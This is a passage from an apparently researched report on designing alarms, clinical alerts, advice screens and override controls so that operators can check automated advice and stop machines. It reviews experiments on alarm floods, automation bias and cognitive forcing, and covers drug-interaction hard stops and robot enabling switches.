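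Fewer alarms alone might not have saved the plant. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and the displays gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. But the flood of alarms made it harder to discover that the valve was shut, because operators who must acknowledge an alarm every few seconds have little time to compare readings.

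Two documents now guide the design of industrial alarm systems. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA 18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. Their main limits are similar:

| Situation | Alarms per operator |
|---|---|
| Normal operation, acceptable | About 1 every 10 minutes |
| Normal operation, roughly the most an operator can manage | About 2 every 10 minutes |
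| Flood | More than about 10 in 10 minutes |

These limits are approximate. They are based on industry experience and on judgements about how long an operator needs to notice an alarm, find the cause, act and check the result. The right number for a plant depends on its process, displays and staff. If each alarm takes four minutes to handle, two alarms in a ten-minute period take up eight of those minutes, and ten alarms would take 40 minutes.

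Some problems take much longer than four minutes. The refining trade magazine PTQ (2025) reports a study in which operators took an average of 18.1 minutes to deal with an abnormal situation using traditional displays, and 10.6 minutes using improved ones. One situation can involve several alarms, so these are not times per alarm. They still suggest that even one alarm every ten minutes is too many if each signals a new and serious fault.

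An average alarm rate can also hide an alarm flood. A plant with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes. Engineers therefore need to examine the worst periods separately.

### Prioritising alarms in a simulated flood

If a flood still happens, a good display might help the operator choose what to deal with first. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. They worked in four groups of 23:

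| Alarm list | Instructions for dealing with a fault |
|---|---|
| All alarms in white | On paper |
| Yellow, orange or red, by priority | On paper |
| Yellow, orange or red, by priority | On screen |
| Yellow, orange or red, by priority | On screen, with an AI system that suggested a shorter set of steps for the current fault |

Each participant dealt with three faults. The first two affected the pressure in a storage tank and set off few alarms. The third caused a flood of alarms, during which the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

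*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the performance results for 87 of the participants. Among people with paper instructions, coloured alarms made little difference in the first two scenarios. In the flood, people with coloured alarms were less likely to let the reactor reach its critical temperature, and they kept it under control for longer. "Response time" in this scenario means how long the participant kept the reactor stable, so longer is better, although the paper's discussion treats the longer time as a drawback.

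The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers made 31 comparisons between the white and coloured alarms. Seven had p-values below the usual threshold for significance, when chance alone would produce one or two. The p-value for overheating was 0.034, which is weak evidence after so many tests. The evidence on time under control was stronger (p = 0.002), but people with white alarms set the cooling more accurately.

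Priority colours may have helped here, but not clearly in prescribing, because the two tasks differ. An operator in an alarm flood has to decide which alarms to handle first, and colour helps with that decision. A doctor with one warning on screen can dismiss it whatever its colour.

Moving the instructions from paper to screen had little effect in the flood. Adding the AI system helped operators a great deal with the simpler faults. They reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and faced fewer alarms. The AI brought no clear benefit in the flood, when operators most needed help. The only significant difference there was that they acknowledged more alarms.

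Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) offer some possible reasons in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others tried to follow the suggestion and the full instructions together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

During the flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. Removing the other alarms from the list is therefore better than telling operators to ignore them. The same paper reports that participants with white alarms reacted more slowly and acknowledged more alarms than other participants. But the later analysis of the computer logs found no significant difference in reaction time between white and coloured alarms, and it found that participants with coloured alarms acknowledged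 more of them in the flood.

The names of alarms can cause errors too. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* (Amazu, McGrory and colleagues, 2024) reports two occasions when a participant saw the alarm PAL01, for low pressure, and followed the instructions for PAH01, for high pressure. The codes differ by one letter in the middle, and the text was black on red, which is hard to read. Writing "LOW pressure" and "HIGH pressure" would make the difference easier to see.

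### Thinning alerts step by step

Suppose a hospital's software interrupts doctors with 1,000 warnings a week during 250 prescribing decisions, or four per decision. The hospital should begin by finding out which warnings are useful. A panel of doctors and pharmacists reviews a sample and estimates that 50 a week point to a prescription that someone should change. Doctors currently change 20 of those 50. The hospital then removes warnings in an order that starts with the safest cuts:

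| Step | Warnings left that interrupt doctors | Useful warnings among them | Share that is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Remove repeats where nothing has changed | 700 | 50 | 7% |
| Remove warnings that require no action | 450 | 48 | 11% |
| Merge warnings that have the same cause | 350 | 48 | 14% |
| Send warnings that can wait to a pharmacist | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The hospital removes repeat warnings first because clinicians almost never act on a warning they have already dismissed. The software should still warn again if the dose, the other drugs or the patient's test results change. The second step, switching off types of warning that almost never require action, is riskier because the panel finds that two of the useful warnings belong to those types.

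If a patient's failing kidneys trigger separate warnings for three drugs, for example, it helps to merge them into one message that names the kidney problem and all three drugs. Merging may be the most valuable step in a control room, where a single fault causes many of the alarms in a flood. The pharmacist then receives 150 warnings a week that can wait a few hours, and eight of them are useful.

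Doctors now see 0.8 warnings per decision instead of four, and one in five is useful instead of one in 20. It makes sense to rank warnings by how severe the harm could be and how soon it could happen only after this reduction, because ranking earlier would waste effort on warnings that are about to disappear. An organisation may already have a suitable scale. ISA's *from alarm floods to highly protected status* describes how the chemical company Solvay based its alarm priorities on its existing corporate risk management system. Few warnings should get the top rank, and even fewer should become hard stops.

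Finally, the hospital has to check whether the change did more good than harm. Doctors used to correct 20 of the 50 dangerous prescriptions each week, or 40%. The change removed two useful warnings, so doctors and pharmacists together must correct more than 20 of the remaining 48, or about 42%, to improve on that. If they correct 60%, they will correct about 29 a week.

This count gives equal weight to all dangerous prescriptions. If one of the two lost warnings was about a potentially fatal drug combination, the hospital should restore it, even if that brings back several useless ones.

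## Presenting advice so that it can be checked and challenged quickly

Automation bias seems to be worst where advice is hard to verify, so the main purpose of an advice screen should be to make verification cheap. A check is worth making if:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Checking advice mostly takes time and attention, which matter more when other patients or alarms are waiting. If a redesign shortens a check from 60 seconds to five, the advice need be only a twelfth as likely to be wrong for the check to be worthwhile. Operators seem to skip checks that take a lot of effort, even though they don't calculate whether each one is worthwhile.

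Advice is easiest to check when the operator doesn't have to leave the page, so the screen should show the two or three deciding facts beside it, such as the patient's weight and kidney function beside a dose. Adding thirty other values would force the operator to search for the ones that matter. If a check involves comparing two numbers, the screen should show both at once so that an interrupted operator doesn't forget one.

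### What the system did not see

Software sometimes leaves out the fact that should decide a case. CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, predicts how severe their COVID-19 will become. It does not account for other emergencies, such as complications of chemotherapy.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 healthcare professionals to make decisions about ten invented patients using CORONET. Two of the patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment, but CORONET recommended sending them home. Fifteen of the 23 professionals followed the recommendation for one of them, whose kidneys were failing three days after chemotherapy, and 11 followed it for the other.

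The second patient's score was explained by a bar chart of the factors that raised or lowered it. The comparison doesn't show whether the chart helped, because the two patients differed and everyone saw them in the same order. Such a chart also can't reveal a factor that the software leaves out.

A plain statement could fill that gap: "This score covers COVID-19 only. It does not consider complications of chemotherapy." It would probably work best if shown only for patients who had recently had chemotherapy, since staff would soon stop reading a disclaimer that never changed. Wysocki and colleagues did not test such a message.

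### Information, recommendations and warnings about errors

A designer can also leave out the recommendation and only help operators test their own ideas. This may be worth trying because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action.

In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) compared the two approaches for broken forearms in children. One system recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons, while the other gave feedback on the user's proposed diagnosis. Both were sometimes wrong. The effect of changing systems did not differ significantly between the 11 doctors and 10 medical students who tried them. De Vries and colleagues suspect that students coped worse with faulty output from the feedback system, but 21 people are too few to tell. The paper's text and the note under its results are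 also inconsistent about which system a positive difference favours.

The suspicion is plausible, because feedback on a diagnosis can help only if the person knows enough to propose a good one. A tired expert may also struggle to propose one, since sleep loss seems to make it harder to think of new ideas. Neither system was tested on people who were tired or busy.

Another approach is to keep the recommendation but break it into parts, or to warn people that it may be wrong. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both with 93 people, mostly psychology students. Participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten job applicants, and did this twice, for different jobs. A dashboard gave each applicant either a single matching score or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. In each task it overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants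 could discover this only by opening the applicants' own pages.

Some participants also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. In the first task, they opened about 15 pages of detailed ratings on average, compared with eight among those who did not read it. They did not choose significantly better applicants in either task, yet they rated their own decisions more highly, which is worrying. Telling people that they were legally responsible for the decision had no detectable effect on their checking or choices.

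The paper's results don't support its abstract's recommendation of less aggregated data as a way to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. People with separate ratings spent longer on the overview page, but they did not look at more of the underlying information or make better choices. The average score was above four out of five in every group, so the task may have been too easy to show a benefit.

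People who opened more of the applicants' pages tended to choose better. To give hurried operators the same benefit, a designer should move the deciding facts to the first page, because an operator who sees only a warning still has to find them.

### Explanations and confidence levels

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether advice is right, but they may also make wrong advice more persuasive. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. About half also saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI.

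On average, each participant changed 1.0 correct judgements to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong judgements to correct ones. The correlation that Matschak and colleagues report implies that participants who were given explanations each made about 0.3 more changes from correct to wrong over the 12 cars. With 200 participants, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The paper's case against explanations is based on a more indirect analysis. People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Those who found it transparent tended to trust its competence and hold it responsible for the outcome, and people with either attitude tended to make more harmful changes. After allowing for these attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent tended to make fewer harmful changes. Explanations could therefore help people spot errors but also make them more willing to defer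 to the AI.

This is a reasonable account, but the experiment randomly assigned only the explanations, not trust or feelings of responsibility, so people who trusted the AI may have differed in other ways. The AI was also right only half the time by design, which is no better than chance in a choice between two answers. Nobody could expect to gain by following it, so the balance of harmful and helpful changes is weak evidence about more accurate systems. Participants faced no time pressure and had no second task.

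In the CORONET study, people who agreed with the tool took a median of 38 seconds per patient with an explanation and 48 seconds without one. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, though that difference could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk that explanations reassure people who already agree. Practice could also account for the faster agreement, because the patients with explanations always came last.

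An explanation is probably most useful when it points to something the operator can check. An operator can glance at the patient to check "based on a weight of 80 kg", but can't do the same for "weight contributed 34% to this recommendation".

Clinicians often ask for a confidence level as well. Of the 23 professionals in the CORONET study, 22 wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was. A confidence level is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten recommendations with 90% confidence turn out to be right. Even then, it covers only what the software considers. A dose based on a patient's old weight can come with very high confidence because the arithmetic is correct.

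There is little evidence that showing an AI's confidence level helps people catch errors. The main experiment on cognitive forcing, described below, tested a version that showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low. This made no detectable difference compared with an explanation alone. Wysocki and colleagues cite research in which showing uncertainty made people trust a prediction more and follow it more often, but only when their cognitive load was low. A busy operator may therefore be unable to use a confidence level.

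### Withholding advice

A system can give no advice instead of giving weak advice with a low confidence level. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to this, in which 455 participants each made eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an answer, usually received advice from an AI and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two decisions and displayed "No advice available." The researchers had told this group that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be useful.

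In the last two decisions, when everyone received advice, the effect depended on how expert people thought they were:

| Participants | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained | Mental burden, always advised (1 to 5) | Mental burden, sometimes abstained (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered themselves expert | 38% | 53% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Others | 73% | 68% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

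Among the self-rated experts, the AI's abstentions seem to have prevented a decline in receptiveness to advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained did not become less receptive. The fall among participants who did not rate themselves as experts could be chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstention worked by relieving experts of the effort of weighing every recommendation, but their own estimate suggests that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. When one group received no advice, the other received a recommendation to switch to a different option, even if their first choice was equally good. Some experts may have grown tired of pointless disagreement, although the researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

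The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment shows that abstention can keep confident people listening, but not that it helps anyone catch errors. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system would abstain on difficult or unusual cases, leaving operators without help when they might want it most.

A missing alert can also mislead operators. The medical students in the prescribing experiment missed more dangers when faulty software raised no alert than when they had no software at all. When a system withholds advice, it should therefore display a message explaining why, such as "No dose suggested: no weight recorded since March", because operators could mistake a blank space for a sign that there is no problem.

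### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think when they make a decision instead of relying on a quick impression. In medicine, it includes checklists and pauses in which a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea to AI advice.

In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three quarters of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the advice, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

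| Found the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice chose the same ingredient as the AI 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used a forcing design. Forcing reduced the harm from bad advice, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions.

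Forcing did not improve results overall. Given that a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, the averages imply that when the advice was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once but about 67% of the time with forcing, apparently because some of them rejected or missed good advice. Forcing is therefore most valuable where following bad advice does much more damage than ignoring good advice.

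The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a quicker method. People who enjoy mental effort seemed to benefit more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants also tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction might choose the wrong system.

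### Thinking first under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested one kind of forcing on people in a hurry. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave its advice either with the puzzle or after the participant's first answer.

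In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw a clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, though they could take longer. The accuracy score gives half a point for a second-best medicine:

| When the advice appeared | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Matched poor advice, no clocks | Matched poor advice, clocks |
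|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| With the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure clearly made people more likely to match poor advice when the advice appeared with the puzzle. When people answered before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller and could be due to chance. There were signs of such a difference in the luggage-screening experiments, but this experiment compared the two orders directly. "Poor advice" here includes second-best medicines, and some people would have chosen the same answer without the AI.

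Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice added 14 seconds per puzzle and did not significantly improve overall accuracy. At that pace, a person would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with 29 when the advice appeared immediately. Immediate advice may therefore suit a long queue of minor decisions, while answering first makes more sense if following a single bad recommendation could kill someone.

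In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between working with and without a clock. Time pressure did not significantly increase how often their answers matched poor advice. But people kept working fast after the clock disappeared, which may have hidden the effect. If staff do the same at work, an hour of emergencies could affect how they check advice for the rest of the shift.

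### Saving forcing for the cases that need it

Forcing requires effort that an operator may not be able to spare. People in the meal experiment rated the forcing systems as more complex but did not find the task harder, though they had nothing else to do. If a nurse handled 200 recommendations in a shift and each forced judgement added 14 seconds, the total would be about 47 minutes. The nurse would soon learn to type any answer that made the advice appear.

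Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. Using it on 5% of the 200 recommendations would take less than two and a half minutes. Good candidates are rare decisions, such as a first dose of a dangerous drug, and cases where the system's confidence is low or its data conflict.

In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found some support for choosing when to show advice according to the person. On hard puzzles under time pressure, participants who had matched poor advice more often scored 70% if they gave an answer before seeing the advice and 55% if they saw it immediately. The others were about as accurate either way and faster with immediate advice. To use this approach, a hospital would need to know which staff over-rely on its software, which could feel like surveillance. Choosing the timing by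 type of decision is simpler and fairer.

Selective forcing has two weaknesses. If the software forces only when its confidence is low, it will miss errors made with high confidence, so high stakes and conflicting data should also trigger forcing. People may also rely more on the advice that still appears immediately. Without time pressure, Swaroop's participants matched poor advice more often when immediate advice was mixed with other formats than when they always received it. This did not happen under time pressure, perhaps because participants were already relying heavily on immediate advice.

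If operators have to ask for advice, they may also fail to get it in a crisis. In Boussemart's missile-planning experiment, participants suddenly had to redo a plan in 90 seconds. Several said afterwards that they should have used the automated help but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Advice that could save a life should appear without a request.

When an emergency leaves no time to pause, the team must rely on decisions it made beforehand. For example, it can agree in advance on the highest dose it will accept from the software without a second opinion.

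### Checklists and set phrases

A checklist reduces what people have to remember in a crisis. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013), 17 operating-room teams managed 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the others. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with checklists and 23% without them.

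This is stronger evidence than most research on advice screens provides, because the participants were real clinical teams in a stressful simulation. But the teams knew they were taking part in a study, and the steps they followed had been agreed on by experts in advance. The evidence shows that people under stress carry out more of a known procedure when they can read it, but it doesn't show that a checklist helps them notice wrong advice from software.

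A checklist for automated advice would have to be very short. It might have the operator check whether this is the right patient, whether the data are current and whether the advice fits what the operator can see. It should replace other instructions on the screen instead of adding to them. In the simulated chemical plant, some participants stopped using the AI after trying to follow both its suggestions and the full procedure.

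Set phrases also make it easier to speak up. Under the two-challenge rule, which aviation and hospital teams use, a person who sees a danger states the concern and repeats it if they get no adequate answer. If the second attempt also fails, they take stronger action, such as calling a senior colleague or taking over. Hospital training often adds a series of increasingly strong phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable", "This is a safety issue". A junior nurse therefore doesn't have to think of polite wording while frightened, and the doctor recognises the phrase as a warning.

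There is little direct evidence on using such phrases against automated advice. They apply most easily when a colleague challenges the person about to accept the advice, for example by saying, "I'm concerned about 400 mg. She weighs 58 kilos." This is how the phrases are ordinarily used, since one person is still persuading another. It could help with strong automation bias, which a better display does little to correct.

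The rule needs changing when an operator works alone with the software, because asking the software again will usually produce the same answer from the same data. The operator can make the first challenge by looking at the data behind the advice, but should make the second by consulting an independent source, such as the scales, another instrument or a pharmacist. If doubt remains, the operator should reject the advice or put the system into a safe state.

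The rule applies even less well to software that challenges a person. People take a colleague's second warning seriously because colleagues seldom repeat themselves without reason, but clinicians who had dismissed a drug warning dismissed almost every repeat of it. A second automated challenge should therefore add new information or go to someone else.

### Redesigning a dose screen

The software recommended 400 mg to the nurse at 4 a.m. because it had used an old weight of 80 kg instead of the current 58 kg. The nurse knew the ward's dosing rule, so she or he needed only one look-up to find the error. A nurse who is new to the ward and also wants to know why the dose is wrong would need more look-ups.

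The old screen shows only the drug, the dose and a button to accept it. The new one shows three more lines:

- Calculation: 5 mg/kg × 80 kg = 400 mg (weight recorded 14 months ago)
- Last weighed: 58 kg (yesterday)
- Not considered: doses given in the emergency department

| What the new nurse needs | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's current weight | Open the chart, remember 58 | Beside the dose |
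| The weight the software used | Open the calculation details, remember 80 | Beside the dose |
| The dosing rule | Open the drug guide, remember 5 | Beside the dose |
| The right dose | Multiply 5 by 58, compare with 400 | Select the current weight; the software recalculates |
| Look-ups on other pages | 3 | 0 |
| Most numbers to carry between pages | 3 | 0 |

If each look-up and the multiplication take 15 seconds, a full check takes a minute on the old screen. On the new one, it might take five seconds. Checking 40 doses in a shift would then take a little over three minutes instead of 40. If a colleague interrupts a check to ask for the keys to the drug cupboard, the numbers are still on the new screen when the nurse looks back.

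Software that can display the new weight should usually use it. But the newer record can also be wrong, for instance if someone typed 58 instead of 85. Showing both weights lets the nurse, who can see the patient, catch either mistake. The second weight has to come from the latest measurement, because a copy of the software's own figure would show 80 kg twice and seem to confirm the error.

The hospital can then reserve forcing for doses where the two weights differ by more than 10% or where nobody has weighed the patient recently. In those cases, the software suggests no dose until the nurse confirms or enters a weight. The extra effort goes into checking the fact most likely to be wrong, which the nurse needs anyway to work out the right dose. In an emergency, the nurse should be able to enter an estimated weight, which the screen labels as an estimate for whoever gives the next dose.

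## Designing the button, switch or screen control that performs the override

An operator who has decided to override a system needs a control that works on the first try. But a control that is easy to use in a panic is also easy to trigger by mistake, with an elbow, a dropped tool or a hasty click. A cover over a stop button makes accidental stops rarer but slows down deliberate ones.

A designer can settle this by comparing the harm of a late override with the harm of a needless one. A guard is worth fitting if:

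needless overrides it prevents × harm of each > late overrides it causes × harm of each

Suppose workers bump a packaging machine's stop button four times a year, and a real emergency happens once every two years. A guard over the button would prevent all four accidental stops but make one emergency stop in 20 too late. That is 0.5 × 1/20 = 0.025 late stops a year, or one every 40 years. Over those 40 years, the guard would prevent 160 accidental stops. If each one halts production for ten minutes, the guard would save about 27 hours of production. But someone could lose a hand in the one late stop, so the button should stay uncovered.

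The opposite choice may be better if a needless stop could hurt someone, as with a pump delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure.

Designers can often reduce the conflict between making an override easy to use and preventing accidental use, because only stopping has to be easy. They can let the operator stop the system with a single movement and require several to restart it. If the system can also resume without much loss, an accidental stop does little damage and the button needs no guard.

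### Enabling switches that use a reflex

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that workers programming a large robot system can activate the wrong function while standing within reach of the arm. Their handheld teach pendant therefore usually has a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch lightly in its middle position, and it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes harder. Epson's current robot manual *Enable Switch* labels the hard-squeezed third position "panic".

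A worker already holding a three-position enabling switch can stop the robot by reflex, either letting go or clenching when startled, before deciding to act or reaching for a button. An ordinary two-position switch runs the machine while pressed and stops it only when released. Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues point out in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery* that a worker who clenches a two-position switch in fright keeps the robot moving.

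There is little published evidence that people in an emergency either let go of a switch or grip it harder. A note in the 1999 American robot standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06, states that tests have shown both reactions, but it does not identify the tests. Fukui and colleagues, who work for the switch manufacturer IDEC, repeat the claim without reporting test data. IDEC's guide, *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, adds that nobody can predict which reaction a person will have.

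The third position is justified even without a precise figure for how often frightened workers clench. If only one in ten did, a two-position switch would still fail in a tenth of emergencies. It would be more useful to know how often people neither clench nor let go. The robot keeps running if a worker freezes with an unchanged grip, or is reading a drawing and hasn't seen the arm move. An enabling switch therefore can't replace a low speed limit or an emergency stop.

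Fatigue also affects the design. Programming can take hours, and Fukui and colleagues note that a worker's grip may loosen or tighten as their attention shifts to the task. The 2006 edition of IEC 60947-5-8, the international standard for these switches, limits the force needed to hold the middle position to 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Reaching the third position must take at least twice the holding force, so that a small change of grip doesn't stop the robot, but this also means that a weak squeeze may not stop it.

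The standards that Fukui and colleagues quote also cover what people may do after the first reaction, or when several switches are in use:

- If a worker clenches the switch and then relaxes, passing back through the middle position must not restart the robot.
- If a pendant has a switch for each hand, fully squeezing one must stop the robot whatever the other hand is doing.
- If two people with their own switches are inside the fence, the robot may move only while both hold the middle position.
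- Dropping the device must not cause a fault that lets the robot move.

These rules come from IEC 60204-1 and the 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots. The switch standard now has a 2020 edition. IDEC says a robot's enabling system must normally meet Performance Level d with Category 3, which broadly means that a single fault must not disable the stop.

ISO replaced the 2011 edition of its robot standard in 2025. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition adds requirements for operating modes. The mode selector should lock in each position, and each position should allow only one mode.

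An enabling switch may protect its user in only one mode. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* explains that the company's enabling buttons are active only in manual mode. In automatic mode the robot moves without them, so releasing or squeezing a button doesn't stop it. Fences or sensors should keep people away from the arm in that mode, but a worker who has relied on the switch all morning could forget that the mode has changed and squeeze it to no effect.

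The same manual describes a way to make needless stops easy to recover from. When a worker lets go of the button in manual mode, the robot stops but keeps its power, and its brakes stay released. An accidental release therefore need not involve a full restart, so the worker has less reason to hesitate before stopping the robot.

### Emergency-stop buttons

An emergency-stop button takes longer to use than a switch already in the hand, but it has to work in every mode. The international standards, as summarised in Machine Design's *Designing with E-Stop Switches*, require the stop to be available at all times and to trigger with a single human action.

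A 1986 master's thesis experiment compared several common arrangements of these buttons. People pressed an unguarded button faster on average than a guarded one and missed it less often. A 3-inch (76 mm) mushroom head, a wide domed button that a person can strike with the palm, did better than an unguarded 7/8-inch (22 mm) button. The results also indicated that redesigning the mushroom head's surface could significantly reduce misses in adverse conditions.

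The misses probably matter more than the speed, because the best and worst buttons in Collins's pendant experiment differed by only 0.06 seconds. Someone whose hand slides off a button has to notice that the machine is still running and strike again. Workers in the Japanese experiment described earlier took about half a second to respond to a robot's wrong movement, so a miss could add about that much to the delay.

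Collins found that people reached buttons on the front of the pendant fastest, apparently because the hand did not have to change direction. Collins therefore recommended putting the stop button on the same face as the other keys. This placement might lead to more accidental presses, which the experiment did not measure. The other keys could also get in the way, so the stop button should stand out from them by its colour, shape and position, as Etherton advises in *The Use of Safety Devices and Safety Controls* (1987).

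ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015) explains how its 2006 edition and related standards fit with EU machinery law. Together with Machine Design's summary, it gives these main requirements:

| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Colour | Red control on a yellow background |
| Shape | Usually a mushroom head |
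| Reach | Clearly visible and quickly accessible; the number and location depend on the machine, its operators and its danger zones |
| Guard | Must not impair access; a full collar is in principle unacceptable, though tests may show that a particular one is suitable |
| Latching | An electrical stop button locks in when pressed; releasing it permits a restart but does not cause one |

The guidance mostly favours speed over preventing accidental use, but it allows a guard if the button demonstrably stays easy to reach. Guards are common on mobile and construction machinery, where debris could block a button or set it off.

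Even a large, brightly coloured button may not work if it can be moved out of place. The Commission rejects the "flap stop", a yellow flap with a large red button that covers a small machine's start and stop controls. Hitting the red button pushes the flap against the stop control underneath, but if someone has left the flap open, hitting the button does not press the stop control.

A long machine may have a trip wire instead of a button, so a worker can stop it from anywhere along its length. Etherton warns that someone may pull the wire in a way that a single switch doesn't detect. An engineer who tests the wire by pulling it once, at the most convenient point, could miss this fault.

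### A near-hard stop for a drug interaction

Clinical software often tries to stop the operator, either with a soft stop, which is a warning the operator can override, sometimes after typing a reason, or with a hard stop, which the operator cannot override alone. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Hard stops are dangerous when the clinician is right, though they are an obvious remedy for frequent overrides.

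*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a "nearly hard-stop" alert about combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Almost 2,000 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, took part at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006.

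For half of the clinicians, the software blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. They could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as was already the practice.

Clinicians reordered the blocked drug within ten minutes after 43% of 194 alerts. In the comparison group, the figure was 86.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, so the rate with the alert was about half as high. Strom and Schinnar report that the alert made reordering 88% less likely after adjustment, but that figure seems to describe a change in odds.

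The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. After about six months, the board ended the trial because the alert might cause harm. Of the 52 patients whose orders triggered it, two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days. Another waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The investigators found no infection or clotting problem that these delays could have caused.

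The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm, because it did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented. Its main outcome was whether clinicians reordered the drug, so a harmful decision to give up on a necessary drug could count as a success. The ten-minute limit may also have exaggerated the benefit by leaving out changes that clinicians in the comparison group made after a later call from the pharmacist.

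The delays are still a serious warning, because they affected one in 13 of these patients. The alert called the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" and told clinicians with such a need to phone the pharmacy. A tired doctor might easily put off that call. The wording that Strom and Schinnar quote does not mention the other exception, for preventive treatment, and one of the four patients missed that kind of treatment. Making the way to override the block obvious might have prevented some of the harm without weakening the block for everyone else.

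The two groups still differed at the end, but the alert also lost some of its effect after the first three months, perhaps because people can get used to even a block that takes effort to pass.

The hospitals later switched to having a pharmacist call any clinician who orders both drugs, according to Penn Medicine. The pharmacist can ask about the patient and recognise an exception, which a fixed block cannot do.

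### Choosing between a warning, a reason and a block

A hard stop makes most sense for an order that practically no patient could need. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, gives the example of insulin. A rate of 20 units an hour is unusual but sometimes right, so a soft stop suits it, while a rate of 200 units an hour should trigger a hard stop. A soft stop also suits an order for warfarin with the antibiotic, because some patients need both.

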